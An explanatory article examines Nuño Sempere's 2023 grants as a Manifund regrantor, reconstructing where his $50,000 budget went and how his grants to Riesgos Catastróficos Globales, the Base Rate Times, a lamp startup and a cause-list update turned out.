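# Nuño Sempere's 2023 grants as a Manifund regrantor

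## The $50,000 budget, the plan for it and where the money went

Manifund is a US charity and website where people post proposals for charitable projects and funders decide in public whether to pay for them. It grew out of Manifold, a prediction market where users bet play money on future events. Most of the money Manifund moves goes to AI safety and other causes popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where time and money do the most good. In 2023 it gave some people, whom it calls regrantors, budgets to grant on their own judgment. Nuño Sempere was one of them, with a budget of about $50,000.

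Sempere had become known for his work with Samotsvety, a forecasting team he helped found. The team won the CSET-Foretell competition "by an absolutely obscene margin", according to the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Sempere quotes on his forum profile. Sempere had also worked on estimation and evaluation at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and posted often on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

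### How a regrant worked in 2023

Manifund announced its regranting programme in July 2023, borrowing the model from the FTX Future Fund, a large grantmaker that pioneered it before collapsing with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. A donor gave money to Manifold for Charity, the registered nonprofit behind Manifund's website, and divided it among regrantors. Each regrantor then looked for established charities, new projects or individuals to fund. Manifund expected most regrants to begin with a conversation between regrantor and recipient and to take less than two weeks after that. Anyone could also post a project on the site through an open call, and regrantors and ordinary donors could contribute to it, much as on Kickstarter.

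After choosing a project to fund, the regrantor posted a public comment giving the rationale for the grant. Manifund's staff checked that the grant was legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. If they approved it, the money went to the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdrew it from there. Anyone could see who had given how much to whom and why, so people with sensitive projects had to look to other funders. Manifund set no official limits on which causes regrantors could fund, but as a US charity it ruled out political campaigns.

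Manifund's staff left it to the regrantor to judge whether a project deserved the money, and their own check was much narrower. Austin Chen, who ran Manifund with Rachel Weinberg, handled the approval for the Base Rate Times, a news site built on prediction markets that Sempere probably also funded. In his comment on the Manifund project page, Chen approved the project as fitting the charity's mission but doubted that readers would keep coming back once the novelty had worn off.

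### The round and Sempere's place in it

Manifund planned to allocate about $2 million over six months, and an anonymous donor had put up $1.5 million. Manifund started with 14 regrantors, whose budgets ranged from $50,000 to $400,000.

That donor nominated the regrantors with $400,000 each, while Manifund chose those with $50,000, including Sempere. According to its review of the year, Manifund paid for the smaller budgets out of its own funds, mainly a general support grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, rather than the donor's money. It called this "hits-based delegating", a bet on unconventional people, many of whom had little or no record as grantmakers. The eleven small budgets added up to $550,000 but came from a pool of $400,000, apparently because Manifund expected some of the regrantors to stay inactive or withdraw.

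Sempere applied after the launch. One week in, Manifund introduced Renan Araujo and Joel Becker as its newest regrantors, and its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* added Ryan Kidd. Neither update lists Sempere as a new regrantor, so he probably started in August 2023 or later. A Manifund funding application that Sempere (2023) posted on his blog that September describes a waitlist of qualified regrantor candidates and about one strong new application a week.

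Regrantors were unpaid but could earn a bigger budget. Within the first month, Manifund gave two active regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch and Evan Hubinger, another $50,000 each to grant.

Readers of the launch announcement raised two worries relevant to Sempere's case. One thought that regrantors with similar backgrounds would find similar projects. The Manifund team conceded that its first cohort was "extremely US/Bay Area-centric" and said it especially wanted applicants from elsewhere. Another reader warned that regrantors might not spend their money. Chen replied that this was among his top concerns, since grants were already coming more slowly than he had expected.

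### What he planned to do with the money

Sempere posted his plans on his Manifund profile and began by saying he did not yet know what he would do. He was considering grants "whose appeal other funding sources can't understand". He also liked what he called Thiel-style funding, presumably after the investor Peter Thiel, which meant backing formidable people outside effective altruism to do things they already wanted to do and that might be very good for the world. Forecasting was one of several items in his plans, and he wanted more experimentation in it.

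The only recipient he named was Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG), a policy group for Spain and Latin America that works on global catastrophic risks, such as nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. He considered giving it "a large chunk" of the budget. The list also included two similar items: grants to Spanish- and German-speaking communities, and "non-AI longtermism", meaning work to improve the long-run future that doesn't focus on AI. These interests were unusual on Manifund, where $1.57 million of the $2.06 million sent to projects in 2023 went to technical AI safety.

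Some of Sempere's ideas were about how to structure a grant. He could offer a bet to someone he doubted, in which he would pay them if they achieved something difficult and they would pay him if they failed. He could also offer a bounty, which would pay the person for succeeding but take nothing from them if they failed.

He also wanted to try things that other funders in effective altruism did not do, partly to learn from the results. He planned to give detailed feedback to people who pitched him, because it might improve their later careers and because he, unlike the big funders, was not yet overwhelmed with applications. He might also pay people for referring applicants, or use Manifold markets on a grant's success to help him decide, though the markets would require grantees willing to be more open than usual. These plans were not binding, and he would take an excellent opportunity wherever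 it came from. He remarked that $50,000 was not a large amount, so he would have to be "fairly strategic, or get more money".

### Where the money went

According to his profile, Sempere has given $40,550 to nine projects since 2023. Two belong to a later round. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a dashboard of regrants, lists $50 from him in May 2025 for an experiment on reducing the need for sleep, and $50 in June 2025 for Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. The other seven projects received $40,450, and four of them are identifiable with varying confidence.

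The most certain grant went to a lamp business. In *A Lumenator Company*, Adrian Regenfuss asked for money to start selling very bright home lighting. The project's page shows $5,000 from Sempere and $1,000 from Isaak Freeman, another regrantor.

Sempere most likely gave the Base Rate Times $1,500, an amount inferred from the transaction list of its founder, Marcel van Diemen. The list shows six gifts in 2023 without naming the donors: $2,500, $1,500, $100, $100, $50 and $25. The $25 was van Diemen's own money, and Becker had publicly offered $2,500. Sempere also wrote a comment on the project that reads like a rationale for a grant.

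David Rivadeneira received a single donation of $1,000 to update a list of candidate charitable causes. A rationale on Sempere's profile seems to refer to this donation. In it, he says he thought the project might have influenced Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps start new charities, and that he negotiated the amount based on the expected number of hours.

The fourth is RCG, which Sempere commented on favourably twice without naming a sum. The group was seeking between $25,000 and $152,000 in the summer of 2023. It almost certainly reached the minimum, because the group, which later renamed itself ORCG, posted a report on its work in 2024 to the same Manifund page.

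Manifund shows the age of a comment instead of its date, so the dates below are approximate.

| Recipient | Date | Sempere's amount | Project's total raised | Basis for his amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCG | Second half of 2023 | Not stated; at most $32,950 or $37,950, depending on how Manifund counts returned money | Probably at least $25,000 | Subtraction from his total |
| Lamp company (Regenfuss) | Summer or autumn 2023 | $5,000, later returned | $6,000 | Named donation |
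| Base Rate Times (van Diemen) | Autumn 2023 | $1,500 (probable) | $4,275 in 2023 | Unnamed transaction, by elimination |
| Update to the Big List of Cause Candidates (Rivadeneira) | Autumn 2023 | $1,000 (probable) | $1,000 | Unnamed transaction and a matching rationale |
| Three unidentified projects | 2023 or later | Unknown | Unknown | Count on his profile |

The three amounts in the table add up to $7,500, which leaves $32,950 for RCG and the three unidentified projects. Most of that probably went to RCG, because Sempere had written that he would give one project, almost certainly RCG, his remaining balance unless he found others he was as excited by. As for the three unidentified projects, his profile has a few short, approving comments on other proposals, including one with "varied and different tools", but no amounts are given with them. Some of the three may also date from after 2023,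 since the total includes grants up to the present.

Regenfuss returned all of his funding, and it is unclear whether the $40,550 still includes Sempere's $5,000. Regenfuss's page still showed $6,000 raised after the return, which suggests that Manifund does not subtract returned grants. In that case, Sempere spent a net $35,450, and about $14,550 of the budget remained, made up of $9,550 that he never granted and $5,000 that came back. If Manifund does subtract returned grants, the lamp company is not one of the nine projects, RCG shares $37,950 with four unidentified recipients, and $9,550 remained. Both calculations assume that the budget was exactly $50,000 and that nobody added to it, which Manifund allowed any donor to do.

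Two large withdrawals in the recent rows of his transaction list were income for his own projects and are unrelated to the regranting budget. One is for $50,000, the same size as the budget, but it follows a $50,000 donation to a project called "Forecasting global disasters". The other, for $15,570, matches to the dollar the total of the fourteen donations listed before it, all to Sentinel, the organisation that Sempere later cofounded to watch for catastrophes.

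Forecasting and epistemics (work on how people come to accurate beliefs) appear to have received less than half of the money, though Sempere's background would suggest more. The Base Rate Times is the only clear case, and its $1,500 is just under 4% of $40,450. Counting the list of causes as epistemics brings the share to about 6%. The share could be higher if some of the unidentified projects were in forecasting, but to reach half, all of them would have to be, and they would need to have received at least $17,725 in total. RCG would then have received no more than $15,225, which is hard to reconcile with his promise to give it the remaining balance. Forecasting grants on Manifund were generally small in 2023, when 35 projects shared $76,000, largely through prize rounds.

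The part of the plan that Sempere most clearly carried out was the "large chunk" for RCG, which also covered the Spanish-speaking and non-AI items. Regenfuss's application had the ambition of a Thiel-style grant, but he was hardly outside effective altruism, since he had signed a pledge to give 10% of his income to effective charities. Sempere mentions no bets or bounties in his comments. The closest he came was telling van Diemen that more money might follow in exchange for specific commitments.

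### How Manifund judged the round

In its review of 2023, Manifund gave regranting 7 out of 10 overall, with 7 for the large regrantors and 8 for the small ones, a group that included Sempere. Manifund was rating its own programme while raising money, and it admitted that the quality of the grants was among the hardest things to evaluate, because it had delegated the choices to people who knew more than it did.

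Some evidence supports the higher mark for the small budgets. The regrantors who held them initiated 11 grants and supported 41, while the five people with up to $400,000 each initiated 5 and supported 15. Manifund found that the well-credentialed people its donor had picked were busy, and that much of their money went unspent until a rush in the last weeks of the year, when it had to reject two recommendations it would otherwise have approved. In the small programme, Manifund had hoped that good regrants would attract outside donations to the regrantors' budgets, but very little money came that way. It also thought it had done too little for grantees after paying them.

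Three years later, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising appeal, listed the early grants that had turned out best. The most successful was to Timaeus, an AI safety research group that got its initial funding of $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an organisation that won a $160 million grant. Manifund estimates that if the $143,000 had bought a stake in a company, that stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total.

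The other 2023 successes are Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming ($335,000); the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk ($38,000 across 2023 and 2024); the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom ($25,000); Rob Long's work on AI consciousness ($7,200); and Neuronpedia, a tool for looking inside neural networks ($2,500). The list also includes a $190,000 grant from January 2024 for a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in AI models.

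None of these grants was Sempere's. In *Who we'd like as regrantors*, Manifund does not name him among the past regrantors it praises for good grants, but it says it is happy with every past regrantor except possibly one, who is not Sempere.

This measure is somewhat unfair to him. Manifund was raising money for AI safety and judged success largely by how much grantees later raised and how fast they grew, so a lamp company or a list of charitable causes was unlikely to feature. The size of his budget is a weaker excuse, since Chen and Becker, who made the Neuronpedia and Long grants, also had about $50,000 each. Chen's $2,500 was the first funding Neuronpedia received, and Becker's $7,200 paid for five weeks of research by Long, who would otherwise have spent that time applying for jobs.

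## The largest commitment: Riesgos Catastróficos Globales

Juan B. García Martínez and Jaime Sevilla founded RCG, the Spanish and Latin American policy group, in 2021, according to García's Manifund profile. García managed research at ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a disaster, and Sevilla directed Epoch, which studies trends in AI. Both sat on RCG's board and checked its work, while paid staff did most of the research.

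The staff started in early 2023 and came mainly from Colombia, Mexico and Spain. They included an anthropologist, a food engineer, a geologist and a lawyer with 11 years in public service. Few of them knew the research on global catastrophic risks, so the board spent much of the spring teaching them through talks, a reading group and a machine learning course. The board later thought the course had run too long.

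RCG had three main lines of work in 2023:

- **Food after a sudden loss of sunlight.** A nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption could fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight, and harvests would fail around the world. Argentina matters here because it might still be able to feed itself and export food. RCG and ALLFED wrote a 60-page report on what an Argentine emergency plan should contain and which public bodies could carry it out.
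- **Disease surveillance.** RCG was drafting a report on how Guatemala could detect and contain new infectious diseases, along with a short article on high-security laboratories in Latin America.
- **AI regulation in Spain.** Spain was setting up a "sandbox", a trial of the rules in the EU's planned AI Act. RCG interviewed experts and proposed policies to test there.

It also began a project on how Latin American countries manage risk in general, hoping to find national plans that were due for renewal.

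Riesgos Catastróficos Globales worked fast, but in an update from about May 2023 it admitted that it relied heavily on a board with little time to check its work, and that some mistakes had probably been published. Its website had received about 1,000 visits since March. It had more success with policymakers, and had built a relationship with some in Argentina. Jorge Torres, its coordinator, wrote on the EA Forum that the general secretary of Argentina's national risk management system was interested in including the subject in future plans.

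### A group about to run out of money

In December 2022, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG) was looking for $733,000 to cover all of 2023. By May it had lowered its target to $186,000 for six months, and it estimated that every $12,000 would keep it going for another month on minimal expenses.

That summer the group lowered its target to $87,000, which would cover salaries and running costs from October 2023 to March 2024. In its appeal on the EA Forum, the group wrote that its major fundraising efforts had failed and that only private donors were keeping it open. Without more money, it would have to wrap up its projects and pause operations by the end of September.

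Its Manifund project, "Support Riesgos Catastroficos Globales", raised $32,500. That would have covered 37% of the $87,000, or a little over two months of the planned budget. At the minimal rate of $12,000 a month, it would have lasted almost three months.

Sempere probably gave most of the $32,500, but other donors may have contributed. If he gave all of it, only $450 of his recorded total would be left for the three unidentified projects, assuming that total still includes the money the lamp company returned.

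It is also unclear whether he paid RCG once or in instalments. His first comment on the project, from around the summer of 2023, reads much like a rationale for a grant: he weighed the case for funding it and concluded in favour. He commented again at the end of the year, when he had finished looking for alternatives. The comments fit either a first payment in the summer and a second in December, or a single payment in December. Money that arrived in December could not have helped RCG through its September deadline.

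### RCG as the default recipient

In his first comment, Sempere supported funding RCG because he thought its direct work was "somewhat valuable" and the group could do a lot to strengthen the effective altruism community in Spain and Latin America. He could imagine an argument that RCG fell short of some funding bar, but he didn't think the argument succeeded. He didn't spell out the argument or say where the bar was.

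In the later Manifund comment promising away his remaining balance, Sempere wrote, "I think this project is my bar for funding". His profile shows the comment without the project's name. RCG fits because at the end of the year he wrote that he was still excited about it and had been waiting to see if he found "more promising options". He made no similar comment about any other project on his profile.

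Sempere chose RCG as his default recipient and compared every other proposal with it. He would fund any proposal that looked better per dollar than RCG, and RCG would get whatever was left at the end of the year.

The rule makes a grantmaker's job easier because it is hard to say how much good a news site or a policy group does in absolute terms, and somewhat easier to say which of the two deserves the next $1,000. Having a default also makes regrantors more likely to spend their money, which Manifund worried they might not do. RCG was asking for up to $152,000, far more than Sempere had, so he had little reason to fear that his last dollar would do much less good there than his first.

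But waiting can do harm when the default recipient is running out of money. Suppose Sempere saw a 20% chance of finding something 50% better than RCG by December. Waiting would then be worth it only if the delay reduced the usefulness of his money to RCG by less than 12.5%. For a group that expects to shut down in September, the loss could easily be larger, because its staff would start looking for other jobs. RCG also couldn't plan around a promise whose size depended on what else Sempere found. He didn't discuss these problems in his comments. An early first payment would have reduced them.

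The rule also depends on the grantmaker having time to look at the alternatives. The main alternative for Sempere's remaining money was Apart Research. He held some money back for it but didn't expect to have time to evaluate it in more depth. A default recipient can then get the money because the grantmaker already knows it.

He doesn't seem to have applied the rule strictly to small sums. He wrote his rationale for the list of charitable causes after the comment about his bar, and credited the project only with "some value" and some value for learning. The list probably didn't excite him as much as RCG did. A careful comparison may not have been worth the time for a grant of about $1,000.

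### Becker's doubts and RCG's reply

Joel Becker, another regrantor, was more sceptical of RCG in the impressions he posted on a separate Manifund page for the group. He liked its senior people. He had worked a little with García, whom he found clear-thinking and resistant to groupthink, and he was impressed with Epoch. He could also easily imagine the projects changing policy in the countries they targeted.

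He questioned how much those policies would matter. Even if the projects went better than 95% of the ways they could go, he didn't think they would tackle the most important bottlenecks in areas like AI and biological risk. He suggested the real value might lie in training junior staff or building a Spanish-speaking movement. He was optimistic about the training because Sevilla had a record of mentoring people, but he was unsure how to value the movement building. He asked RCG which of these routes it considered most important and what its own 95th-percentile outcome would look like.

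In its reply on Manifund, RCG described a future in which several Spanish-speaking countries had put its best ideas into their national risk plans. The group would have stable funding, a wide network of partners and workshops in different countries, and risk managers in the region would have heard of longtermism. These would be signs of a successful organisation, but RCG didn't say how much smaller the risk of a catastrophe would be, which was Becker's question.

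RCG's specific examples were more convincing. It was drafting a chapter on the loss of sunlight for Argentina's 2024-2030 risk reduction plan, and it argued that Argentina and its neighbours would be pivotal to the food supply in a nuclear winter. On AI, it pointed out that Spain held the presidency of the EU Council until the end of 2023. It knew an expert who would oversee discussions in September on how the AI Act should treat foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, and it was in touch with a member of the European Parliament.

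The food work is RCG's best answer to Becker, since a country that can export food during a global famine is plausibly a bottleneck in its own right. But Becker's examples were AI and biological risk, and on those RCG mostly listed its access and activities. A contact in the negotiations is useful, but RCG didn't say which provision it hoped to change or how the change would make an AI disaster less likely.

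The group said its training had taken staff from knowing little about the field to contributing to reports within a couple of months. It had little room to expand this mentoring because Sevilla and García were short of time. It was also unsure whether to put more effort into community building.

Sempere rated the direct work as only somewhat valuable and put a good deal of weight on the community. Becker found that part the hardest to value, and RCG wasn't sure it should prioritise it. Sempere never explained how a policy group would strengthen the community, or how he would tell if it had.

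### What the group went on to do

RCG continued past its September deadline, and by December 2023 it had renamed itself Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG). In its review of 2023, ORCG counted four reports and four academic papers, and said journals had accepted three of the papers. The reports covered food in Argentina, AI in Spain, disease in Guatemala and risk management across Latin America.

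The Argentine work got furthest with a government. ORCG's chapter went into the working manual of a technical commission for the national plan, and the government published it as an internal document. That is an achievement for a group less than a year into its work, but it does not mean that Argentina adopted or funded any of the measures. In the summer, RCG had expected the plan to be the first in the world with a section on a sudden loss of sunlight.

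On the AI Act, ORCG wrote a position paper for the final negotiations between the EU institutions and another paper on how to define highly capable AI. It later judged that the final law improved on Parliament's draft on many of the points ORCG had discussed. Many other groups were lobbying over the same text, so it is hard to tell whether ORCG influenced it.

In 2024, ORCG took part in drawing up the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with support from Longview Philanthropy. It also published a report on using Europe's public supercomputers for AI safety research and other beneficial purposes. Outside AI, it surveyed biosafety professionals in nine Latin American countries, who most wanted training programmes and stronger regulation. Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, wrote a prologue for the new edition of its report on Latin America, which got the group some press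 coverage.

By then, larger funders were paying for ORCG's AI work. Open Philanthropy, a major effective altruism funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $110,000 for ORCG's AI policy research and diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. It recommended another $212,510 over two years for AI Risk Explorer, a website about AI risks for policymakers and researchers. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, dates the second award to October 2024.

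Within weeks, in November 2024, ORCG warned in *Don't let other global catastrophic risks fall behind* that most of its planned 2025 projects on pandemics, food and general risk management would probably not go ahead without new donations. The six projects it listed would have cost between $280,000 and $435,000 in total. One was an exercise in which Argentine officials would rehearse their response to a sudden loss of sunlight, the natural next step after the chapter for the national plan.

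A later emergency appeal, probably from early 2025, asked for much less. ORCG wanted at least $55,000 within a month, and said it would use the response to decide whether to continue its non-AI work at all. It had three projects ready:

- helping Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica to apply an OECD framework for new kinds of critical risk;
- persuading Brazil to put a loss of sunlight into its national risk plan;
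- running a biosecurity workshop in Mexico.

It is unclear whether the appeal succeeded. The AI work had funding through 2025 and seems to have continued after that. In August 2026, ORCG's website listed an AI risk analyst, Husanjot Chahal, who had worked at OpenAI and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

### How much credit the grant deserves

ORCG never published an account of what the Manifund money paid for. The final report on the project page is ORCG's general review of 2024, which the group also posted on the EA Forum. Readers therefore have to infer the grant's effect from the dates and the group's budget.

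RCG achieved some of its best results before it received Sempere's money. It had finished the Argentine food report by May 2023, and by the summer, when it was still looking for funding, it had been invited to contribute to the national plan. By then the AI report was out and the Guatemala report was in review. Sempere's money can at most have helped the group follow up on this work and start its next projects.

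The grant's counterfactual impact depends mostly on whether RCG would have closed without it. If so, Sempere and the other donors who kept it open share the credit for everything that followed, including the work that Open Philanthropy later funded. If another donor would have stepped in, or the staff would have worked unpaid for a couple of months, the grant made much less difference. Private donors had already carried RCG through two funding gaps, so another rescue was plausible. But RCG had announced that it was about to stop operating, and its applications for large grants had failed.

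This could change a good deal depending on when Sempere paid. A first payment before October would have come when RCG was closest to closing. If he paid only in December, someone else had already kept RCG running through the autumn, and his money would have helped it through the winter instead.

RCG did fairly well by Manifund's standard of how much grantees raise afterwards. Its two Open Philanthropy grants total $322,510, about ten times what the Manifund project raised. But Open Philanthropy could have spent that money on other AI projects, so the earlier donors can't be credited with its full value. The standard also fits this grant poorly, because Sempere had wanted to support longtermist work outside AI, the part of ORCG's work that the larger funders didn't pay for.

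## Small grants to individuals and how they turned out

Apart from RCG, Sempere's identifiable grants in 2023 went to three people working mostly alone. Van Diemen ran a news site, Regenfuss wanted to sell lamps, and Rivadeneira planned to update a list of charitable causes. All three projects have closed. Regenfuss returned his $5,000, so the grants cost about $2,500 net, assuming the other two donations were Sempere's.

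There are few clues about who Sempere's three unidentified recipients were. In one comment on his Manifund profile, he called "bundling" a neat idea, apparently for a prediction platform, but he didn't mention money. His comment praising a proposal's varied tools dates from 2024, so it probably isn't about a 2023 grant.

### The Base Rate Times

Van Diemen wanted people to get their news from forecasts instead of pundits. He took current stories, found the matching odds on several forecasting sites and charted how they were changing. In his launch post, *I made a news site based on prediction markets*, he quoted a headline about Taiwan bracing for "China's fury" over a visit by the US politician Nancy Pelosi. His own version put the risk of a conflict between China and Taiwan at 14%, up from 7%. He thought a reader could use that number to decide whether to leave Taiwan. His long-shot goal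 was to popularise prediction markets the way the website FiveThirtyEight had popularised opinion polls.

Van Diemen first asked for money in early 2023, after leaving a corporate job. His Manifund proposal, *Like The Economist meets Metaculus*, sought $20,000, enough for about four and a half months. He was taking part in a trial of an impact market, in which investors pay for projects at the start and a grantmaker later buys the credit for those that succeed. Scott Alexander described the trial in Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results*. According to a wiki page on the *Base Rate Times*, nobody invested in van Diemen's site, and he built it with his own money.

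The site did well in the trial anyway. In *Austin's Scores*, Austin Chen counted it among three projects that accounted for almost all of the value, though he had at first thought it looked like a scam or was too grandiose. He warned that he had given too much weight to the money and time behind a project when scoring it.

Van Diemen also posted *The Base Rate Times* on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI, where it became a curated post. One reader there found a flaw in the headlines. Van Diemen had written that the risk of a clash between NATO and Russia had fallen from about 9% in early April to about 5% in early June. But the forecasts were for a clash before fixed deadlines, 12 June and 1 July, and the chance of that shrinks as the deadline approaches, even if the danger on any given day stays the same.

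If the daily danger is constant and the chance of a clash in the three months before 1 July is 9%, the chance with one month left would be 1 − 0.91^(1/3), or about 3%. A forecast of 5% at that point would mean that the daily danger had gone up. Van Diemen agreed that the headline was misleading and fixed it.

A later LessWrong reviewer liked having several platforms on one page but thought the site lacked some of what it needed to be really useful. During scares about nuclear war in Ukraine, the reviewer had found purpose-built pages more helpful.

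**What he asked for.** On the project's Manifund page, van Diemen set out a budget of about $327,000 for one year. It included $90,000 for his salary and $78,200 as a buffer against delays and other surprises. Becker asked what he would do with much less, and he gave three options:

| Use of the money | $10,000 | $35,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring people for particular projects or tasks | None | $15,000 | $50,000 |
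| Van Diemen's salary before tax | None | $3,600 | $32,600 |
| Technical consultations | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Content creation | $2,600 | $6,400 | $6,400 |
| Content from expert forecasters | $1,200 | $2,400 | $3,600 |
| Tools, expenses and administration | $1,200 | $2,400 | $2,400 |

He raised $4,275, less than half of the smallest option. At the rate in his first pitch, it would have covered about a month.

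Becker offered the first $2,500. He already found the site useful, but he generally distrusted forecasting projects because he often couldn't see how even a very successful one would improve the world. He kept the grant small to get the money out quickly and to send other regrantors a credible signal, but neither worked very well. The money took months to arrive, perhaps because van Diemen hadn't signed the grant agreement, although Manifund later advertised that it could pay grantees within days. Other donors added $1,750, $1,500 of which probably came from Sempere.

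Before making the grant, Sempere asked van Diemen whether a lack of money was holding him back and whether he could put in more effort if he had more. Van Diemen, who was working on the site in his spare time, said yes and sent the details privately on Twitter. Sempere then wrote that the project could be valuable. He hoped van Diemen would be "a bit more ambitious" and have more time before the money ran out.

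Sempere didn't say publicly which "specific commitments" he wanted in exchange for more money. Van Diemen's transaction list has no later donation to the project above $100, so Sempere almost certainly never made a second grant.

In his first pitch, van Diemen aimed for 20,000 to 25,000 visitors a month to his site within about 18 months, roughly a tenth of the traffic of the forecasting site Metaculus. He would also have settled for about 1,000 paying supporters. When a Manifund user asked about his monthly views, he sent the numbers privately, so it is unclear how close he came. His Twitter following had reached 4,500 by autumn 2023, far above the 250 he had expected at launch, but had grown to only about 5,000 by the following March.

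That month he was seeking funding on Manifund again. Saul Munn, a commenter, wrote that the site hadn't made much progress in about six months, which was most of the time since the regrantors' money arrived. Osnat Katz spoke to van Diemen and attributed the slow progress to two problems. Few events both made the headlines and attracted enough forecasters to produce good odds, and it was hard to connect the forecasts to what people were discussing on social media. Van Diemen sold stakes in the project for $499, and his account balance suggests that the money was still there in 2026.

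Sempere (2025) wrote on Bluesky in September 2025, "Sad that The Base Rate Times died", but didn't say when or why it had closed. The site is probably still closed in 2026.

David Glidden also found this hard to keep up. He started a daily newsletter with a similar idea while on leave from his job, as he explained in *Announcing The Prediction Post*, but later gave it up for lack of time. He and van Diemen both saw that news sources weren't citing prediction markets, and Alexander observed in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that most still don't, even when many readers would care about the outcome. The idea may have needed a better-funded team, or most readers may not much want odds with their news. Chen's worry about repeat visits points to the second explanation, and the slow growth in followers fits it.

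### The lamp company

A lumenator is a home-made lamp that produces more than 20,000 lumens, compared with about 800 for an ordinary household bulb. Some people in the effective altruism and rationality communities build them to feel more alert or to get through dark winters. Shops sell therapy lamps for the same purpose, but they are dimmer and the user has to sit directly in front of them.

Regenfuss wanted to sell ready-made lumenators for under $500. A hobbyist's materials cost $250 to $400, and he expected a profit of $50 to $100 per lamp. He assumed 10,000 buyers in each of ten cities in Europe and North America, for a total profit of $5 million to $10 million. He would have donated a tenth of it under his pledge. The 100,000 buyers were only about 0.1% of the people in those cities, but he had no sales or orders to support the number.

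He budgeted €7,500 for six months and asked for €5,000, with the rest coming from his savings. He planned to review the project every month, spend his own money first and return what was left of the grant if he gave up. He estimated a 25% to 30% chance of being profitable after six months.

Chen liked the idea but doubted that Regenfuss could turn it into a business. He told Regenfuss, who had never built a lumenator, to build one and then test demand by asking ten people for a $100 deposit each in return for a discount. Chen said he would probably invest at least $10,000 himself if both went well. Regenfuss thought he could do both within two weeks and promised to report back, but he never posted the results on the project page.

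Sempere asked why starting the company was better than what Regenfuss would otherwise do. Regenfuss replied that his work on AI alignment would probably have little impact, and that an existing organisation could easily find someone else to do his job there. He also thought it was better to try the company first, because the comfort of a job would probably stop him from ever starting it, whereas he could still look for a job if the company failed.

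This seems to have persuaded Sempere, who gave $5,000, roughly the whole request. He liked the lamps but "particularly" liked the part about a more ambitious life trajectory, a phrase from the proposal's title. He also asked Regenfuss not to return leftover money, but to switch to a better opportunity or keep the money until one came along.

Freeman, who gave the other $1,000, had built his own bright lighting and would have preferred to buy a good product. He wanted someone with hardware experience on the team and thought the timetable was too slow, particularly the two months of legal work.

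The project ended within months. Regenfuss learned of three competitors, and the two he talked to seemed further along and didn't want to team up. Chen later noted on a forum that one of them, Brighter, was taking advance orders for a 50,000-lumen floor lamp with a list price of $1,499. That is about $30 per thousand lumens, compared with $25 for a $500 lamp that just met Regenfuss's minimum brightness. Such a lamp would have cost about a third as much as Brighter's, but it would not have given much more light per dollar.

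His company would therefore have made little difference to whether people could buy bright lamps. He had listed existing products as one of the most likely reasons for failure, and he might have found some of them if he had spent a week searching before he applied.

Sempere was mainly betting on Regenfuss himself, and the result of that bet is harder to judge. Regenfuss decided against startups in general and accepted a job for at least ten months that he considered a better fit. The grant gave him a cheap way to find this out, but it didn't lead to the more ambitious path Sempere had wanted to support, at least in the following year.

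### The update to the Big List of Cause Candidates

By 2020, effective altruists had written dozens of forum posts proposing new problems that they thought deserved more attention. Sempere (2020) gathered and sorted these proposals in *Big List of Cause Candidates*. Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute had suggested the project.

A list like this goes out of date as people post new ideas. Picón (2022), in *Big list of cause candidates*, collected the proposals from January 2021 to March 2022, which were later added to the original post. Rivadeneira's project was the next update, so Sempere was probably paying someone to continue his own work.

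The case that Sempere was the donor rests on the rationale on his profile. He wrote there that the project "may have influenced" Charity Entrepreneurship. This strengthens the match because the original list had been available for almost three years, while the update hadn't started and so couldn't have had any influence. He also had an obvious interest in the subject.

Sempere based the amount on expected hours but didn't publish the hours or the rate. At $20 an hour, $1,000 would pay for 50 hours, which is probably enough to search two years of forum posts but not to evaluate many of the ideas in them. Two more entries in the rationale read only "None", presumably in answer to questions about reservations and conflicts of interest. He had no obvious financial stake in the list, but mentioning that he had written it would have been useful.

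Rivadeneira closed the project around the middle of 2024. In his final report, he wrote that he had trouble meeting the goals in the time available and had spent the money on salaries. He didn't mention any partial list that someone else could finish.

### Size, conditions and refunds

The Base Rate Times grant was the least suited to its purpose. Sempere wanted van Diemen to spend more time on the site, but $1,500 is a little over four days' pay at the salary in the full budget, and even the $10,000 option left no money for a salary. Small grants can work well when the amount is enough for what they are meant to fund. Becker's $7,200, for example, paid for five weeks of Long's research.

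A small first grant can also be a test, but then the funder and the grantee both need to know what result would lead to more money. Van Diemen had already published a traffic target, so Sempere could have offered, for example, another $5,000 once the site reached 10,000 visitors a month. He may have proposed something similar in private.

More money might not have saved the site, since the shortage of good forecasts on newsworthy events was largely outside van Diemen's control. Raising Sempere's grant from $1,500 to $10,000 would also have left $8,500 less for RCG, his default recipient, enough to cover about three weeks of its minimal expenses.

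With the list, he apparently paid for expected hours in advance, so he bore the whole risk that Rivadeneira wouldn't finish. A bounty, one of the ideas in his original plan, would have moved that risk to Rivadeneira, who might reasonably have refused to work for weeks without knowing whether he would be paid. Paying half at the start and half on publication would have capped the loss at $500. A $1,000 grant hardly justifies a long negotiation, but splitting the payment would have taken only one extra sentence in the agreement.

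Sempere's request to Regenfuss was more unusual. He gave no reason for it, but a good one is that a grantee who has to return the money if he quits has an incentive to continue a bad project. Letting him keep it frees him to stop as soon as he learns about the competitors. The request also makes sense for a funder who cares more about the person than about the lamps.

Regenfuss returned the money anyway because he had a job for at least ten months, other projects could use the money in the meantime, and he could apply again once he had a clear idea. Returning a grant seems right if the funder has somewhere good to send the money. Sempere had a good alternative in RCG, where $5,000 would have covered about 12 days of minimal expenses.

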